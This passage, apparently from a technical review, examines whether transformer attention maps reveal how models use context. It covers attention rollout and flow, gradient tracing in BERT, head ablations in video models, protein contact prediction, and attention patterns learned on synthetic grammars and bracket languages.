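| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | Sentences from film reviews | Whole film reviews |
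|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even attention | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Ordinary model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The ordinary model's weights were useful on every task, so they had picked out informative words. The adversarial model's weights did worse than uniform attention on both kinds of film review, so its good predictions must have depended on how its recurrent network had distributed information across positions. Wiegreffe and Pinter still agreed that alternatives exist in some tasks, and that this should make researchers cautious about treating attention as the only correct explanation.

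Alternative attention weights may be easier to find for some tasks than for others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same kind of adversarial training did not produce different attention for question answering or sentence inference. Wiegreffe and Pinter's tasks all had two possible answers, which meant many combinations of words could lead to the same answer.

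### What carries over to attention range

These numbers don't transfer directly to transformers, which have many heads whose outputs pass through further layers. The evidence for attention weights is better within a single head. Pascual and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly each vector entering a BERT head affected the head's output. In 90 percent of heads, these effects had a correlation above 0.85 with the attention weights. The texts had at most 64 tokens, short enough to avoid Brunner and colleagues' problem. Agreement was much weaker when Pascual and colleagues traced the effects back to the original words, because earlier layers had already mixed information from different words.

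The dispute does not affect the weights claim, since a measured attention distance is correct whether or not the prediction depends on it. But it counts against using an attention map to infer the function claim, that the model needs short-range attention in early layers and long-range attention in late layers. A model might attend to distant tokens in its last layers and still predict just as well with different attention weights.

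Wiegreffe and Pinter's comparison with uniform attention suggests a useful control, retraining the model without learned attention in the layers in question. If performance stays the same, how far those layers attend can't be essential to the task. The speech encoders that did equally well without attention in their top two layers are an example.

### Why a head attends where it does

Work from 2025 and 2026 tries to explain the weights themselves by splitting the score before the softmax into parts, much as Kamoda and colleagues did for GPT-2's first layer. Researchers describe a token's vector as a sum of features, which are directions that stand for properties such as "is a fruit". The score is then

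score = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ sᵢⱼ + constant terms

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i in the attending token, zⱼ is the strength of feature j in the attended token, and sᵢⱼ is how strongly the head matches the two. The constant terms come from the parts of the query and key that don't depend on both tokens' features.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives this formula for features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large set. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic use such interactions between features to extend attribution graphs, which trace how a model arrives at an output.

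Attention weights depend only on the differences between tokens' scores. If a pair of features adds 3 to the score of one token, that token's weight rises about twentyfold relative to the others. If it adds 3 to every token's score, the weights stay the same.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find features without a sparse autoencoder. The method multiplies queries with keys that match them in one property and averages the results, does the same with keys that don't match, and takes the difference between the two averages. The difference shows which directions in the queries and keys the head uses to compare that property.

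In one test, Lee and colleagues gave Llama 3.1-8B nine statements such as "the jam is in box Z" and asked where one of the items was. Some heads found the right box partly by the item's identity and partly by its place in the order of statements. When the researchers swapped both kinds of information between two boxes' keys, most of the attention moved to the other box. Swapping random directions had almost no effect. In another test, heads picked out the fruits or animals in a list, and swapping the category information moved only some of the attention, so these heads must also use other features. The method also requires researchers to choose the properties in advance.

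These results matter for attention range because a head that attends to particular content can look local on one text and long-range on another. Analyzing what determines the attention scores could distinguish such heads from those that attend mostly at certain distances. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) offers a way to do this for images by splitting each patch's vector into an average, a part that depends on position and a part that depends on content, and examining which parts make two patches interact.

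Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the low-dimensional signals that earlier parts of a model write into tokens' vectors and that cause a later head to attend to those tokens. For a long-range head in a late layer, this could identify which earlier components wrote the signals that cause it to attend to a distant token.

Explaining why a head attends to a token doesn't explain what information the head takes from that token. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) notes that the features that determine a head's attention score are not necessarily the ones that matter for its output. In the box test, for example, "jam" helps the head find the right place, but the answer is the letter Z.

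*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes both where heads attend and what they contribute for a single connection, in a model given extra training to use fewer connections. Features for quantities and opposites help a position attend to the token three positions back, and the heads' value and output matrices then convert the representation of "large" into that of "small".

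## How short-range attention adds up across layers

Short-range attention can carry information a long way over several layers, because each layer works on vectors in which earlier layers have already combined information from nearby tokens.

Suppose that in every layer, each position takes half of its new vector from its own old vector and half from the previous position's. The residual stream could supply the first half and a previous-token head the second. After two layers, a quarter of a position's content comes from its own token, half from the token before it, and a quarter from two tokens back. Each further layer acts like another coin toss that either leaves the source of the content where it was or moves it back by one token.

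| Layers | Average step in the layer | Average distance to the source | Standard deviation | Share from the position's own token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | 6% |
| 12 | 0.5 | 6 | 1.7 | 0.02% |

After 12 layers, about 96 percent of the content comes from tokens 3 to 9 positions back. A plot of attention distance by layer would be a flat line, yet the information becomes more global with every layer. The information claim is therefore true of this model and the weights claim is false. (The numbers apply to positions at least 12 tokens into the text. Closer to the start, the causal mask makes content pile up on the first token.)

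Chowdhury uses the same counting for untrained models. If attention supplies a share a of each layer's output and the residual stream supplies the rest, the share of the content that has taken exactly r attention steps after L layers is

C(L, r) · aʳ · (1 − a)ᴸ⁻ʳ

where C(L, r) is the number of ways to choose r layers out of L.

### Stacked windows

Some models limit attention in each layer to a window, so their maximum reach is easy to calculate. If a window covers W positions, including the query's own, one layer reaches W − 1 positions back. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, give the reach of L layers as L × (W − 1), or 6,132 tokens for 12 layers and a window of 512. People usually round this to L × W, which gives 6,144 tokens. In *Longformer*, the window extends in both directions, so the 6,144 tokens are split into about 3,072 on each side. If the window covers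 only every second token, the receptive field doubles to about 12,288 tokens with the same number of attention weights.

This is the maximum, and very little information arrives from that far away. *LT2* (2026), a study of transformers that run the same layers several times, calculates where the content would come from if every query spread its weight evenly over its window and there were no residual stream. For 12 layers and a window of 512, the average source is 3,066 tokens back, with a standard deviation of 512, so a token 6,000 back contributes practically nothing. The standard deviation grows with the square root of depth, while the average distance grows by 255.5 tokens with each layer. *LT2* says the effective receptive field grows with the square root of depth, but this is true only of its spread.

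The residual stream shortens the reach. *LT2* assumes that it supplies 95 percent of each layer's output. Each attention step then passes on only 5 percent of the content, so 0.25 percent remains after two steps. *LT2* concludes that information from more than about 1.5 windows away is negligible at any depth. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* puts the effective reach at around one window, also regardless of depth.

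The argument in *LT2* leaves out the number of ways the two steps can occur. Twelve layers contain 66 pairs of layers, and by the formula above, about 10 percent of the content has taken exactly two steps, or 40 times the 0.0025 figure. The average number of steps also grows with depth, from 0.6 in 12 layers to 5 in 100. In the half-and-half example, the same argument would limit the reach to about 13 tokens at any depth, but after 48 layers the average source is 24 tokens back. Reach therefore grows with depth, but slowly when the residual stream is this strong. After 12 layers the average source is only 0.3 windows back, compared with six windows without a residual stream, so "layers times window" is a very poor guide to what a model uses.

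Trained heads don't spread their weight evenly, so only experiments can show how much information they pass on. DeLise and Cromelin ran five language models with a memory of the latest 512 positions. Whenever a new token arrived, the model discarded the oldest position's keys and values. It left the rest unchanged, including many it had computed while older tokens were still available. Each prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler text and then asked for the code. The researchers compared the model's scores for four candidate answers, so guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

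Just after the code's own keys and values became inaccessible, accuracy was 32 and 47 percent for two small Qwen models, 82 percent for Llama 3.1 8B, 97 percent for Mistral 7B and 100 percent for Meta's Muse Glimmer. Later positions must have stored information about the code that the models could still access. In a harder version, the code lay 32 to 256 positions before the start of the window, and at least 512 tokens of filler separated it from the instruction that identified it. Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9 percent and Mistral 39.9 percent, while the others were close to chance.

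The published designs of Mistral and Muse Glimmer both include sliding windows, so models may learn to relay information when they are trained with windows. But the five models differ in many other ways, so DeLise and Cromelin propose training matched models to test this.

*How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) compares vectors layer by layer in a trained model with 128-token windows. The vectors of nearby positions became steadily more similar with each windowed layer, relative to vectors 4,096 positions apart. This would happen if neighboring positions kept collecting content from overlapping stretches of text, even though the window is the same size in every layer.

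### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two methods for tracing attention back to the original tokens. Attention rollout has three steps:

1. Average the attention maps of all heads in a layer.
2. Account for the residual stream by replacing this average A with ½A + ½I, where I is the identity matrix, in which every position attends only to itself.
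3. Multiply the resulting matrices of all layers up to the one of interest.

Each row of the product lists the input tokens' contributions to one position, as shares that sum to 1. The half-and-half example is the rollout of a model whose heads all attend to the previous token. Using these shares instead of the raw weights in the formula for mean attention distance estimates the distance to the source.

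Attention flow uses the same matrices but treats each connection as a pipe with a limited capacity. It then computes the largest amount that could flow between each input token and the position of interest.

Take a model with two tokens, A and B, and two layers, with the residual stream already included. In the first layer, A takes 0.5 from itself and 0.5 from B, while B takes 0.1 from A and 0.9 from itself. In the second, A takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from B. The table traces A's final vector back to the input:

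| Input token | Route through A | Route through B | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, then 0.5 | 0.4, then 0.1 | 0.30 + 0.04 = 0.34 | 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| B | 0.6, then 0.5 | 0.4, then 0.9 | 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |

Rollout multiplies the weights along each route, while flow limits each route to its smallest weight. In the second layer, A takes most of its vector from itself, but rollout attributes two thirds of the content to B. The flow values add up to 1.5 because the algorithm calculates the maximum for each token separately, so they need rescaling before they can be used to calculate a mean distance.

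Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 4 for rollout and by 16 for flow. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) left flow out of its experiments for this reason, and *AtMan* (2023) describes flow as requiring too much computation for large language models.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer model that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one token at a time with an unknown-word marker and measured how much the prediction changed. The table shows the rank correlation between these changes and the attention of the token that the model used for classification:

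| | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Tracing attention back clearly helped in the upper layers, but the advantage nearly vanished in a larger model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. In that model, none of the three methods had a correlation above 0.14 with the gradients of the prediction.

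Both methods average the heads and ignore the feed-forward networks. They also treat attention weights as amounts of content, whatever the length or direction of the value vectors, so they can't account for contributions that cancel out.

Another weakness of rollout is its assumption that the residual stream supplies half of each layer's output. Under this assumption, only about one part in 17 million of a token's content remains untouched by attention after 24 layers. If the share were 95 percent, 29 percent would remain untouched. Herasimchyk and colleagues found that assuming a fixed half predicted the measured influence in trained language models hardly better than leaving out the residual stream. Their predictions became accurate only when they estimated the strength of attention separately for each layer.

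Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, gives an extreme example with two tokens that attend only to each other. If the rollout gives the residual stream a weight of 50 percent, both positions hold the same equal mixture of the two tokens after one layer, and they remain identical in every later layer. If the weight were 60 percent, they would stay different.

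Abnar and Zuidema warned that the mask in causal models biases both methods towards early tokens, and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. When *AtMan* adapted rollout to a model that generates text about images, large artifacts appeared at the last two image patches. Rollout also located the relevant objects less precisely, scoring 43.6 compared with 65.5 for the paper's own method.

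Rollout is still in use. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) defends it as a close readout of how a vision transformer routes information, but notes that its map doesn't depend on the predicted class. Rollout usefully illustrates how attention steps combine across layers, but the attention distances it gives depend heavily on the assumed strength of the residual stream.

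### Tracing gradients back to the input in BERT

Gradients avoid most of these assumptions because they pass through the whole computation, including value vectors, feed-forward networks and normalization. Pascual and colleagues found that in BERT, gradients taken with respect to the vectors that enter a head agree closely with the head's attention weights. On the same 1,800 short texts, they also traced each head's output back to the original input tokens. They divided each token's effect by the total over all tokens, so the results sum to one, as attention weights do.

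These shares matched the attention weights less closely in deeper layers. After four layers, the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. So although an attention map from BERT's last layers describes the head's own step well, it is a poor guide to which words the head's output depends on.

The two measures can lead to different conclusions about the same layer. In BERT's early layers, heads attended mostly to preceding tokens, and in later layers mostly to following ones. Pascual and colleagues found the same shift in German and Arabic versions of the model. But when they traced the later heads' outputs back to the input, the outputs depended much more evenly on preceding and following words. The following tokens had already taken in earlier context, so attending to them also brought in information from before the query token.

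A head that attends locally can still produce output that depends on distant words. Some heads attended almost only to the query's own position and its neighbors, along the diagonal of the attention map. In later layers, these heads' outputs depended on words throughout the text, though nearby words still tended to contribute the most.

For some heads in the first four layers, tracing did confirm the attention pattern. These heads attended only within their own segment of the input, between two separator tokens, and their outputs also depended mainly on words from that segment. Tracing did not show this pattern in deeper layers. The early-layer result directly supports the information claim in BERT because it concerns dependence on the original words, not the length of an attention step.

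Pascual and colleagues also found that heads attending to the separators depended on words from the whole text, and they conclude that BERT stores general context there. This finding is compatible with the evidence that separators act as attention sinks and contribute little, because the shares always sum to 1 however small the head's output is. A head could depend on the entire text and still add almost nothing to the residual stream. Gradients also describe only the effects of very small changes, so removing a word completely could have a different effect.

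### Short-range heads in a video model

*Beyond Head Importance*, published in November 2026, tested whether short-range attention adds up to long-range effects across the layers of a trained model. It mainly studies V-JEPA, a model that learns from video by predicting the features of hidden parts. The version in the study has 24 layers with 16 heads each. The researchers ranked all 384 heads by mean spatial attention distance and kept either the shortest-range half or the longest-range half.

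They then changed the vector of a token in the center of the video by 2 percent of its length and measured how much the vectors at other positions responded. They measured the long-range effect at the 52 tokens along the edge of the 14 × 14 grid, at the same moment in the video. In early layers, these tokens responded more strongly when the model had its long-range heads. In deeper layers, the response through the short-range heads caught up and then became stronger. This response also spread to other moments in the video, although most of the short-range heads had a short range in time as well.

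The long-range half of the heads produced weaker responses overall, so the edge tokens may have responded less because the whole signal was weaker, not because it traveled less far. Dividing the response at the edge by the response near the center, separately for each half, would help distinguish these explanations. The two halves also differ in depth, since the short-range heads were more common in the middle layers.

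A second experiment measured how much the heads matter for recognizing actions. In each of 3,000 trials, the researchers disabled a random quarter of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average over many videos and positions. They ranked each head by the average loss of accuracy in the trials in which it was disabled. They then disabled specific quarters of the heads, and afterwards restored attention in those heads with fixed kernels. A fixed kernel gives every relative position in space and time the head's average weight for that position, so the weights no longer depend on the video, though the head still collects value vectors from the current video.

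| Disabled quarter of the heads | Accuracy lost | Share of the loss recovered with fixed kernels | Loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest spatial range | 43.6 points | 56% | About 19 points |
| Highest individual importance | 34.3 points | 27% | About 25 points |

Disabling the most local heads did more damage than disabling the heads that ranked as most important individually, probably because heads with similar functions can compensate for each other. When a random quarter of the heads is disabled, most of the local heads remain, so each one seems less important than the group. For the quarter of heads with the shortest range in time, fixed kernels recovered 75 percent of the loss.

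The recovery suggests that the local heads do much of their work by combining neighboring positions in a fixed way, as a convolution does. If so, their short range comes largely from a preference for certain positions and less from the video's content. The remaining 19 points show that either content still matters or an average kernel is too crude a substitute.

Three other video models gave broadly similar results. In two of them, disabling the most local quarter of heads again hurt action recognition more than disabling the most important quarter, and in the third the losses were comparable. The long-range heads also mattered, since disabling them first lowered accuracy more than starting with the least important heads.

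The tests were small. Action recognition used 1,000 videos of ten types of action, with 280 for testing, so the gap between 43.6 and 34.3 points corresponds to about 26 videos. The researchers measured accuracy with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that they trained from scratch on the model's output after each change. A probe can fail even when the information is still present, if it is in a form the probe can't read. The experiments grouped heads by range across all layers, so they support the importance of short-range attention in general but don't test whether a model needs short-range attention in early layers and long-range attention in late ones.

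## Tests against structure known in advance

When researchers already know the structure of the data, such as the grammar of a sentence, the shape of a folded protein or the rules of an artificial language, they can check whether the tokens a model connects belong together. Attention distances and traced influence don't show this. Checking against known structure is the strongest way to read structure from attention, but it needs a careful baseline.

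### A head that looked grammatical

Vig and Belinkov compared GPT-2's attention with grammatical dependencies, which link each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. They used an automatic parser to identify these links. For each head, they calculated dependency alignment, the share of attention weight that connects tokens linked by a dependency, again leaving out the first token.

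Head 11 in layer 4 had the highest alignment of all 144 heads, at 0.42. Attention to random pairs would score only about 0.07, because a sentence of 28 words has 27 dependencies among its 378 pairs of words. But head 11 is the previous-token head described earlier, whose weights hardly vary between sentences. It scores 0.42 because two adjacent tokens in these sentences have a 42 percent chance of being related, not because its attention adapts to each sentence's grammar.

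A fair baseline therefore has to match the head's distances:

expected alignment = Σ F(d) · p(d), over all distances d

Here F(d) is the share of the head's weight that goes to tokens d positions back, and p(d) is the probability that two tokens at that distance are related. Vig and Belinkov give p as 0.42 for adjacent tokens, 0.07 at a distance of 5 and 0.02 at a distance of 10. The second head in this table is invented:

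| Head | Where its weight goes | Measured alignment | Expected from distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4, head 11 | Previous token | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Invented head | 10 tokens back | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The invented head has a much lower alignment, but it attends to related words five times as often as its distance predicts, which is evidence that it has learned grammar. The baseline shows only that the previous-token head's attention doesn't depend on grammar. That head may still help GPT-2 with grammar, since the identity of the previous word is useful for many purposes.

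The same problem affects the earlier finding that attention agrees best with grammar in layers 2 to 4, where distances are shortest. Across GPT-2's heads, alignment fell as mean attention distance rose (correlation −0.73). For this model, short attention distances could largely explain the common claim that middle layers handle syntax. The baseline Vig and Belinkov plotted next to the layer scores was the share of all token pairs that are grammatically related, so it did not account for distance.

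### Contacts in folded proteins

Proteins are a harder test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which can bring together amino acids that are far apart in the chain. *BERTology Meets Biology* (Vig, Madani and colleagues, 2020) counted two amino acids as in contact if they were within 8 angstroms (0.8 billionths of a meter) of each other but at least six positions apart in the chain, so a head that always attends from each amino acid to the next scores zero.

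They examined five transformers that had learned to predict amino acids from the rest of the chain, with no information about its shape. Attention to contacts could still help with this task because amino acids that touch tend to interact chemically, so each carries information about the other.

Using 5,000 proteins, the researchers took every attention weight above 0.3 and calculated how often it connected a contact. Only 1.3 percent of all pairs are contacts. The best head in each model did far better:

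| Model | Strong attention on contacts, best head |
|---|---|
| TapeBert | 44.7% |
| ProtAlbert | 55.7% |
| ProtBert | 58.5% |
| ProtBert-BFD | 63.2% |
| ProtXLNet | 44.5% |

These differences from 1.3 percent remained statistically significant after a correction for testing every head. Vig and colleagues also shuffled each token's attention weights at random for comparison. Neither baseline controls for how far away each head tends to attend. For example, a head that always preferred amino acids six to ten positions away might beat 1.3 percent without recognizing anything about the protein. A fixed preference seems unlikely to reach 45 to 63 percent, since proteins fold in so many ways, but Vig and colleagues didn't measure how much of the result is due to distance.

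Vig and colleagues first tried two better controls: a model with random weights and one trained on shuffled sequences. Neither produced an attention weight above the 0.3 cutoff, so the score was undefined. The paper also defines a version of the score without a cutoff, which would have worked for both controls.

The heads most aligned with contacts were in the deepest layers. In TapeBert, attention to contacts was concentrated in the last layers, while attention to local folds such as helices was spread more evenly. This resembles a local-to-global hierarchy, but a layer that attends only to positions fewer than six away can't score on contacts at all. With classifiers trained on the tokens' vectors, contact information built up gradually over many layers, while with those trained on the attention weights, it appeared mainly in the last one or two. A model may therefore start to represent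 a structure in a different layer from the one where its attention starts to match it.

### Predicting contacts from attention

Rao, Meier and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure learners*, predicted contacts from attention maps in proteins they had not used to choose the heads. Their main model, ESM-1b, has 660 heads. They made each map symmetric, then subtracted the amount expected from each amino acid's overall attention, which reduces the effect of positions that every query attends to. A logistic regression with one weight per head combined the maps into a contact probability for each pair of amino acids. They fitted the weights on only 20 proteins with known structures, using a penalty that favored few heads.

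They then tested it on 14,842 other proteins. For a protein with L amino acids, they took the L most confident predictions and counted how many were right. The main competitor, Gremlin, works without a transformer. It lines up related versions of one protein and estimates which positions vary together. The table covers only long-range contacts, at least 24 positions apart:

| Method | Correct among top L | Correct among top L/5 |
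|---|---|---|
| TAPE transformer | 11.2% | 17.9% |
| ESM-1, 6 layers | 13.2% | 21.5% |
| ESM-1, 12 layers | 23.7% | 39.3% |
| ESM-1, 34 layers | 34.7% | 56.0% |
| Gremlin, same sequences as ESM | 31.3% | 55.5% |
| Gremlin, larger optimized collection | 39.3% | 62.8% |
| ESM-1b | 41.1% | 66.1% |

The TAPE model in the first row is the TapeBert of the earlier study. Its best head put 44.7 percent of its strong attention on contacts, but its attention as a whole predicts long-range contacts poorly. Both results can be right because the earlier score measures how often strong weights fall on contacts, not how many contacts the head misses, and a head could qualify with as few as 100 strong weights across 5,000 proteins.

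Results from Rao and colleagues indicate that the contacts come mostly from the language model, not from the 20 proteins used to train the regression. The single best head, with no weighting, reached 29.3 percent precision, and a plain average of the ten best reached 38.5. Fitting the regression to Gremlin's predictions instead of real structures gave 39.9 percent. With only one training protein, the median was 38.4, although the result varied a lot with the choice of protein. Contact precision also rose roughly in line with how well each model predicted amino acids during training.

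In another experiment that bears on the distance problem, the researchers inserted runs of the amino acid alanine into 1,000 proteins. Inserting up to 64 alanines in the middle of a protein did little harm. An insertion of 64 moves every pair of amino acids on opposite sides of it 64 positions further apart, so heads that relied on a fixed separation would have lost those contacts. This is better evidence that the attention follows the amino acids themselves than any baseline comparison could provide.

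Heads also specialized by range. In separate regressions for contacts at four ranges, the shortest 3 to 5 positions apart and the longest 24 or more, 104 heads were related to contacts at only one range. One head had a strong positive weight for the nearest contacts and a strong negative weight for the most distant.

Some apparent errors were real contacts missing from the measured structure used as the reference. In one example, the model's predictions seemed far from any true contact, but the protein works as a pair of identical chains, and the predicted contacts were between the two.

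Averaging predictions over 64 related sequences raised ESM-1b's precision from 41.1 to 42.6 percent. In *MSA Transformer*, Rao, Liu and colleagues later built this idea into the network with a model that takes a set of aligned, related sequences as input and applies attention along the rows and columns of the alignment.

### A hierarchy with an adjustable cutoff

Artificial data lets researchers remove long-range structure and leave everything else unchanged, which they cannot do with a protein's long-range contacts, even though its shape is known. Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Structured Data*, generated sequences from a tree. A root symbol, one of four possible symbols, turns into a pair of symbols, each of these turns into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 symbols. The model receives only these 16. Each possible pair has only one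 possible parent, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the complete sequence to the root.

A setting k cuts off the upper part of the hierarchy. At level k, the symbols no longer come in linked pairs. The generator draws each one separately given the root, with the same probabilities it would have had in the full tree, and then continues as usual. Strong correlations remain only within blocks:

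| k | Size of correlated blocks |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 symbols |
| 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 |

The best possible predictions come from an algorithm called belief propagation. It works up the tree from the visible symbols, computing how probable each value of each parent is, and then back down to the missing symbol. For example, in a smaller, invented grammar, A turns into AA or BB with equal probability, and B turns into AB 95 percent of the time and BA otherwise. The root is equally likely to be A or B. The task is to predict the missing symbol in "? B A A".

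1. The last two symbols, AA, can only come from a parent A.
2. The parents are therefore AA, which a root A produces with probability 0.5, or BA, which a root B produces with probability 0.05.
3. If the first parent is A, the missing symbol is B, since A produces BB with probability 0.5. If the first parent is B, the missing symbol is A, since B produces AB with probability 0.95.
4. The two options have weights of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, so the missing symbol is B with a probability of 84 percent.

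If the sequence ends in AB instead, the same steps give 50 percent. If it ends in BB, the answer is 84 percent again, because BB has the same parent as AA. The distant symbols matter only through their parent, so it helps to combine neighbors first and then pass on a summary.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues trained transformers with four layers and one head per layer. When the task was to fill in one hidden symbol, the models' probabilities closely matched those of belief propagation. The match was looser but still clear on random sequences unlike any in training.

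The attention maps, averaged over 10,000 sequences, changed with the cutoff k. With k = 4, attention was nearly even. With k = 3, it focused on immediate neighbors. As k fell further, blocks appeared and grew to about the size of the correlated blocks in the data. For k = 0 and k = 1, each layer combined larger blocks than the layer before it. The architecture was the same every time, so the data must have caused the differences.

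Classifiers trained on each layer's frozen vectors gave results consistent with the maps. From vectors that had passed through n layers, they could identify a token's ancestors up to about n levels above it, but they did worse on higher ancestors. In models trained on cut-off data, they recovered ancestors only up to the cutoff. In this setting, results from the same models support the weights claim, the information claim and the data claim.

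The paper also constructs a four-layer transformer that carries out belief propagation exactly. In each layer, a token attends evenly to the block next to its own, and the blocks double in size from layer to layer. The mean attention distances are 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens, so attention goes from local to global with depth. Garnier-Brun and colleagues present this construction only to prove that such a solution exists, not to describe what their models learned.

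In this construction, position alone determines the attention. Every sequence has the same tree, so the token next to position 1 is always its sibling. A purely positional head can therefore reflect the true structure, whereas in English, grammatical structure varies from sentence to sentence. Because the tree is fixed, it can also appear in a map averaged over 10,000 sequences.

The pattern across layers also depended on the training task. Models trained to name the root performed equally well, and their maps contained blocks of the expected sizes, but any order across the layers was hard to see. Such a model reads all 16 final vectors at once, so no single token has to collect the whole hierarchy. Models with three layers learned to name the root almost as efficiently as those with four, and models with two could also reach the best possible accuracy. So a clear gradient with one layer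 per level depends partly on the researchers' choice to give the model as many layers as the tree has levels.

### Grammars with more freedom

Context-free grammars are closer to language because their trees can vary in shape and length. Garnier-Brun and colleagues summarize two studies from 2023, by Zhao and colleagues and by Allen-Zhu and Li. Both trained classifiers on the hidden vectors of transformers that had learned such grammars. The results suggested that the transformers use dynamic programming, which analyzes short stretches first and reuses those analyses for longer ones. Neither study found a fully plausible account of how the network does this. Other work found that transformers can fall short of the optimal algorithm when a grammar is very ambiguous.

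Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, returned to a fixed tree to compare architectures. Each symbol has m equally likely expansions, and there are v symbols at each level. The model has to predict the last token of the sequence. Correlations between tokens weaken exponentially with their distance in the tree, so a learner needs more data to detect the higher levels. The theory puts the number of training sequences needed to uncover ℓ levels well above

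v · m²ˡ⁺¹ / (1 − f) for a transformer (with l = ℓ), and v · mˡ⁺² / (1 − f) for a convolutional network

where f is the share of all possible symbol groups that the grammar uses. For pairs of symbols with v = 16 and m = 4, f is 0.25 and the thresholds are:

| Levels uncovered | Transformer | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 5,500 |
| 3 | 350,000 | 22,000 |

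The measured learning curves followed the predicted slopes. Cagnetta and colleagues also trained networks with the convolutional network's local connections, which matched the tree, but with separate weights at each position. These improved as fast as the convolutional network at first, then slowed to the transformer's rate. Local processing alone therefore did not explain the convolutional network's lasting advantage, which came from reusing the same filter everywhere. This reuse lets the network apply a rule it has found in one place to the whole sequence.

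The transformers learned in steps, relying first on the token just before the gap and later on larger and larger parts of the context. By the end, replacing a hidden symbol changed the final vector a lot, but expanding the same symbol differently changed it little. In the small grammar above, that would mean treating AA and BB alike. Convolutional networks showed the same behavior. Garnier-Brun and colleagues also found that short-range correlations came first in training. These results concern the order of learning, though, and a model could learn long-range structure last without placing it in its last layers.

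### Brackets without a visible stack

The most serious challenge to interpreting attention maps comes from a simple hierarchical language of balanced brackets, in which "[ ]" is valid and "[ ( ] )" is not. To predict a closing bracket, a model has to identify the last unmatched opening bracket. Programmers do this with a stack, a list in which each opening bracket is added to the top and removed when its closing bracket appears. The obvious attention pattern would be a head that attends to the last unmatched opening bracket, and an earlier study had reported such heads.

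Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a model can track nested brackets without a head that attends to the last unclosed one. If the first layer has worked out each bracket's type and depth, a head in the second layer can attend evenly to everything. Each opening bracket gets a value vector, and its closing partner gets the same vector with the signs reversed, so matched pairs cancel. In "[()", only the square bracket's vector remains, so the next closing bracket has to be "]". The structure is all in the value vectors, and the flat attention map doesn't show it.

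A head can also attend unevenly to the two brackets of a matched pair. If it gives the opening bracket three times as much weight as its partner, the partner's value vector can be three times as long to compensate. The ratio must then be the same for every closing bracket that acts as a query. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They prove that, under mild assumptions, a two-layer model whose first layer passes on only type and depth must satisfy it to predict optimally at every length. This is because a matched pair should not affect what follows. If each pair left even a small trace in the head's output, the traces of enough pairs would outweigh the bracket that matters. For models that are only close to optimal on texts of a given length, the trace must shrink as the length grows.

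This allows a huge variety of attention maps, but training might still favor the stack-like one. Wen and colleagues tested this with two-layer, one-head models on sequences of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and up to four levels of nesting. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97 percent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns were not stack-like. Models whose attention was fixed to be even scored over 99 percent.

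To measure the variety, the researchers trained each kind of model from 40 random starts and added up the squared differences between pairs of maps on one bracket sequence:

| Models compared | Average difference between maps |
|---|---|
| Random maps, no model | 2.85 |
| Standard, without position encoding | 2.27 |
| Standard, with position encoding | 2.20 |
| First layer restricted to type and depth | 0.24 |

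Two standard models that solved the same task thus learned maps almost as different from each other as two random maps. In the last row, however, where the models met the restriction that the theorem assumes, those with the same setup learned similar maps, although changing the learning rate or how the first layer encoded depth still changed the maps considerably.

The models' accuracy dropped on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so a defender of attention maps could also fairly object that they hadn't really learned the language. Wen and colleagues improved accuracy on long sequences by adding a training penalty for changing predictions when matched brackets appear in front of the text. The penalty brought the models closer to the balance condition and didn't rely on a stack-like attention map. Checking the balance condition requires the value vectors as well as the attention weights, so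 a plot of attention can't show whether a model meets it.

Tidy attention maps can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a four-layer model to copy a bracket sequence, a task that requires no information to pass between tokens. In one layer, attention went to closing brackets, and in another it avoided one type of bracket. A reader who knew only that the data were brackets would probably have concluded that the model was parsing them.

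### What follows for natural data

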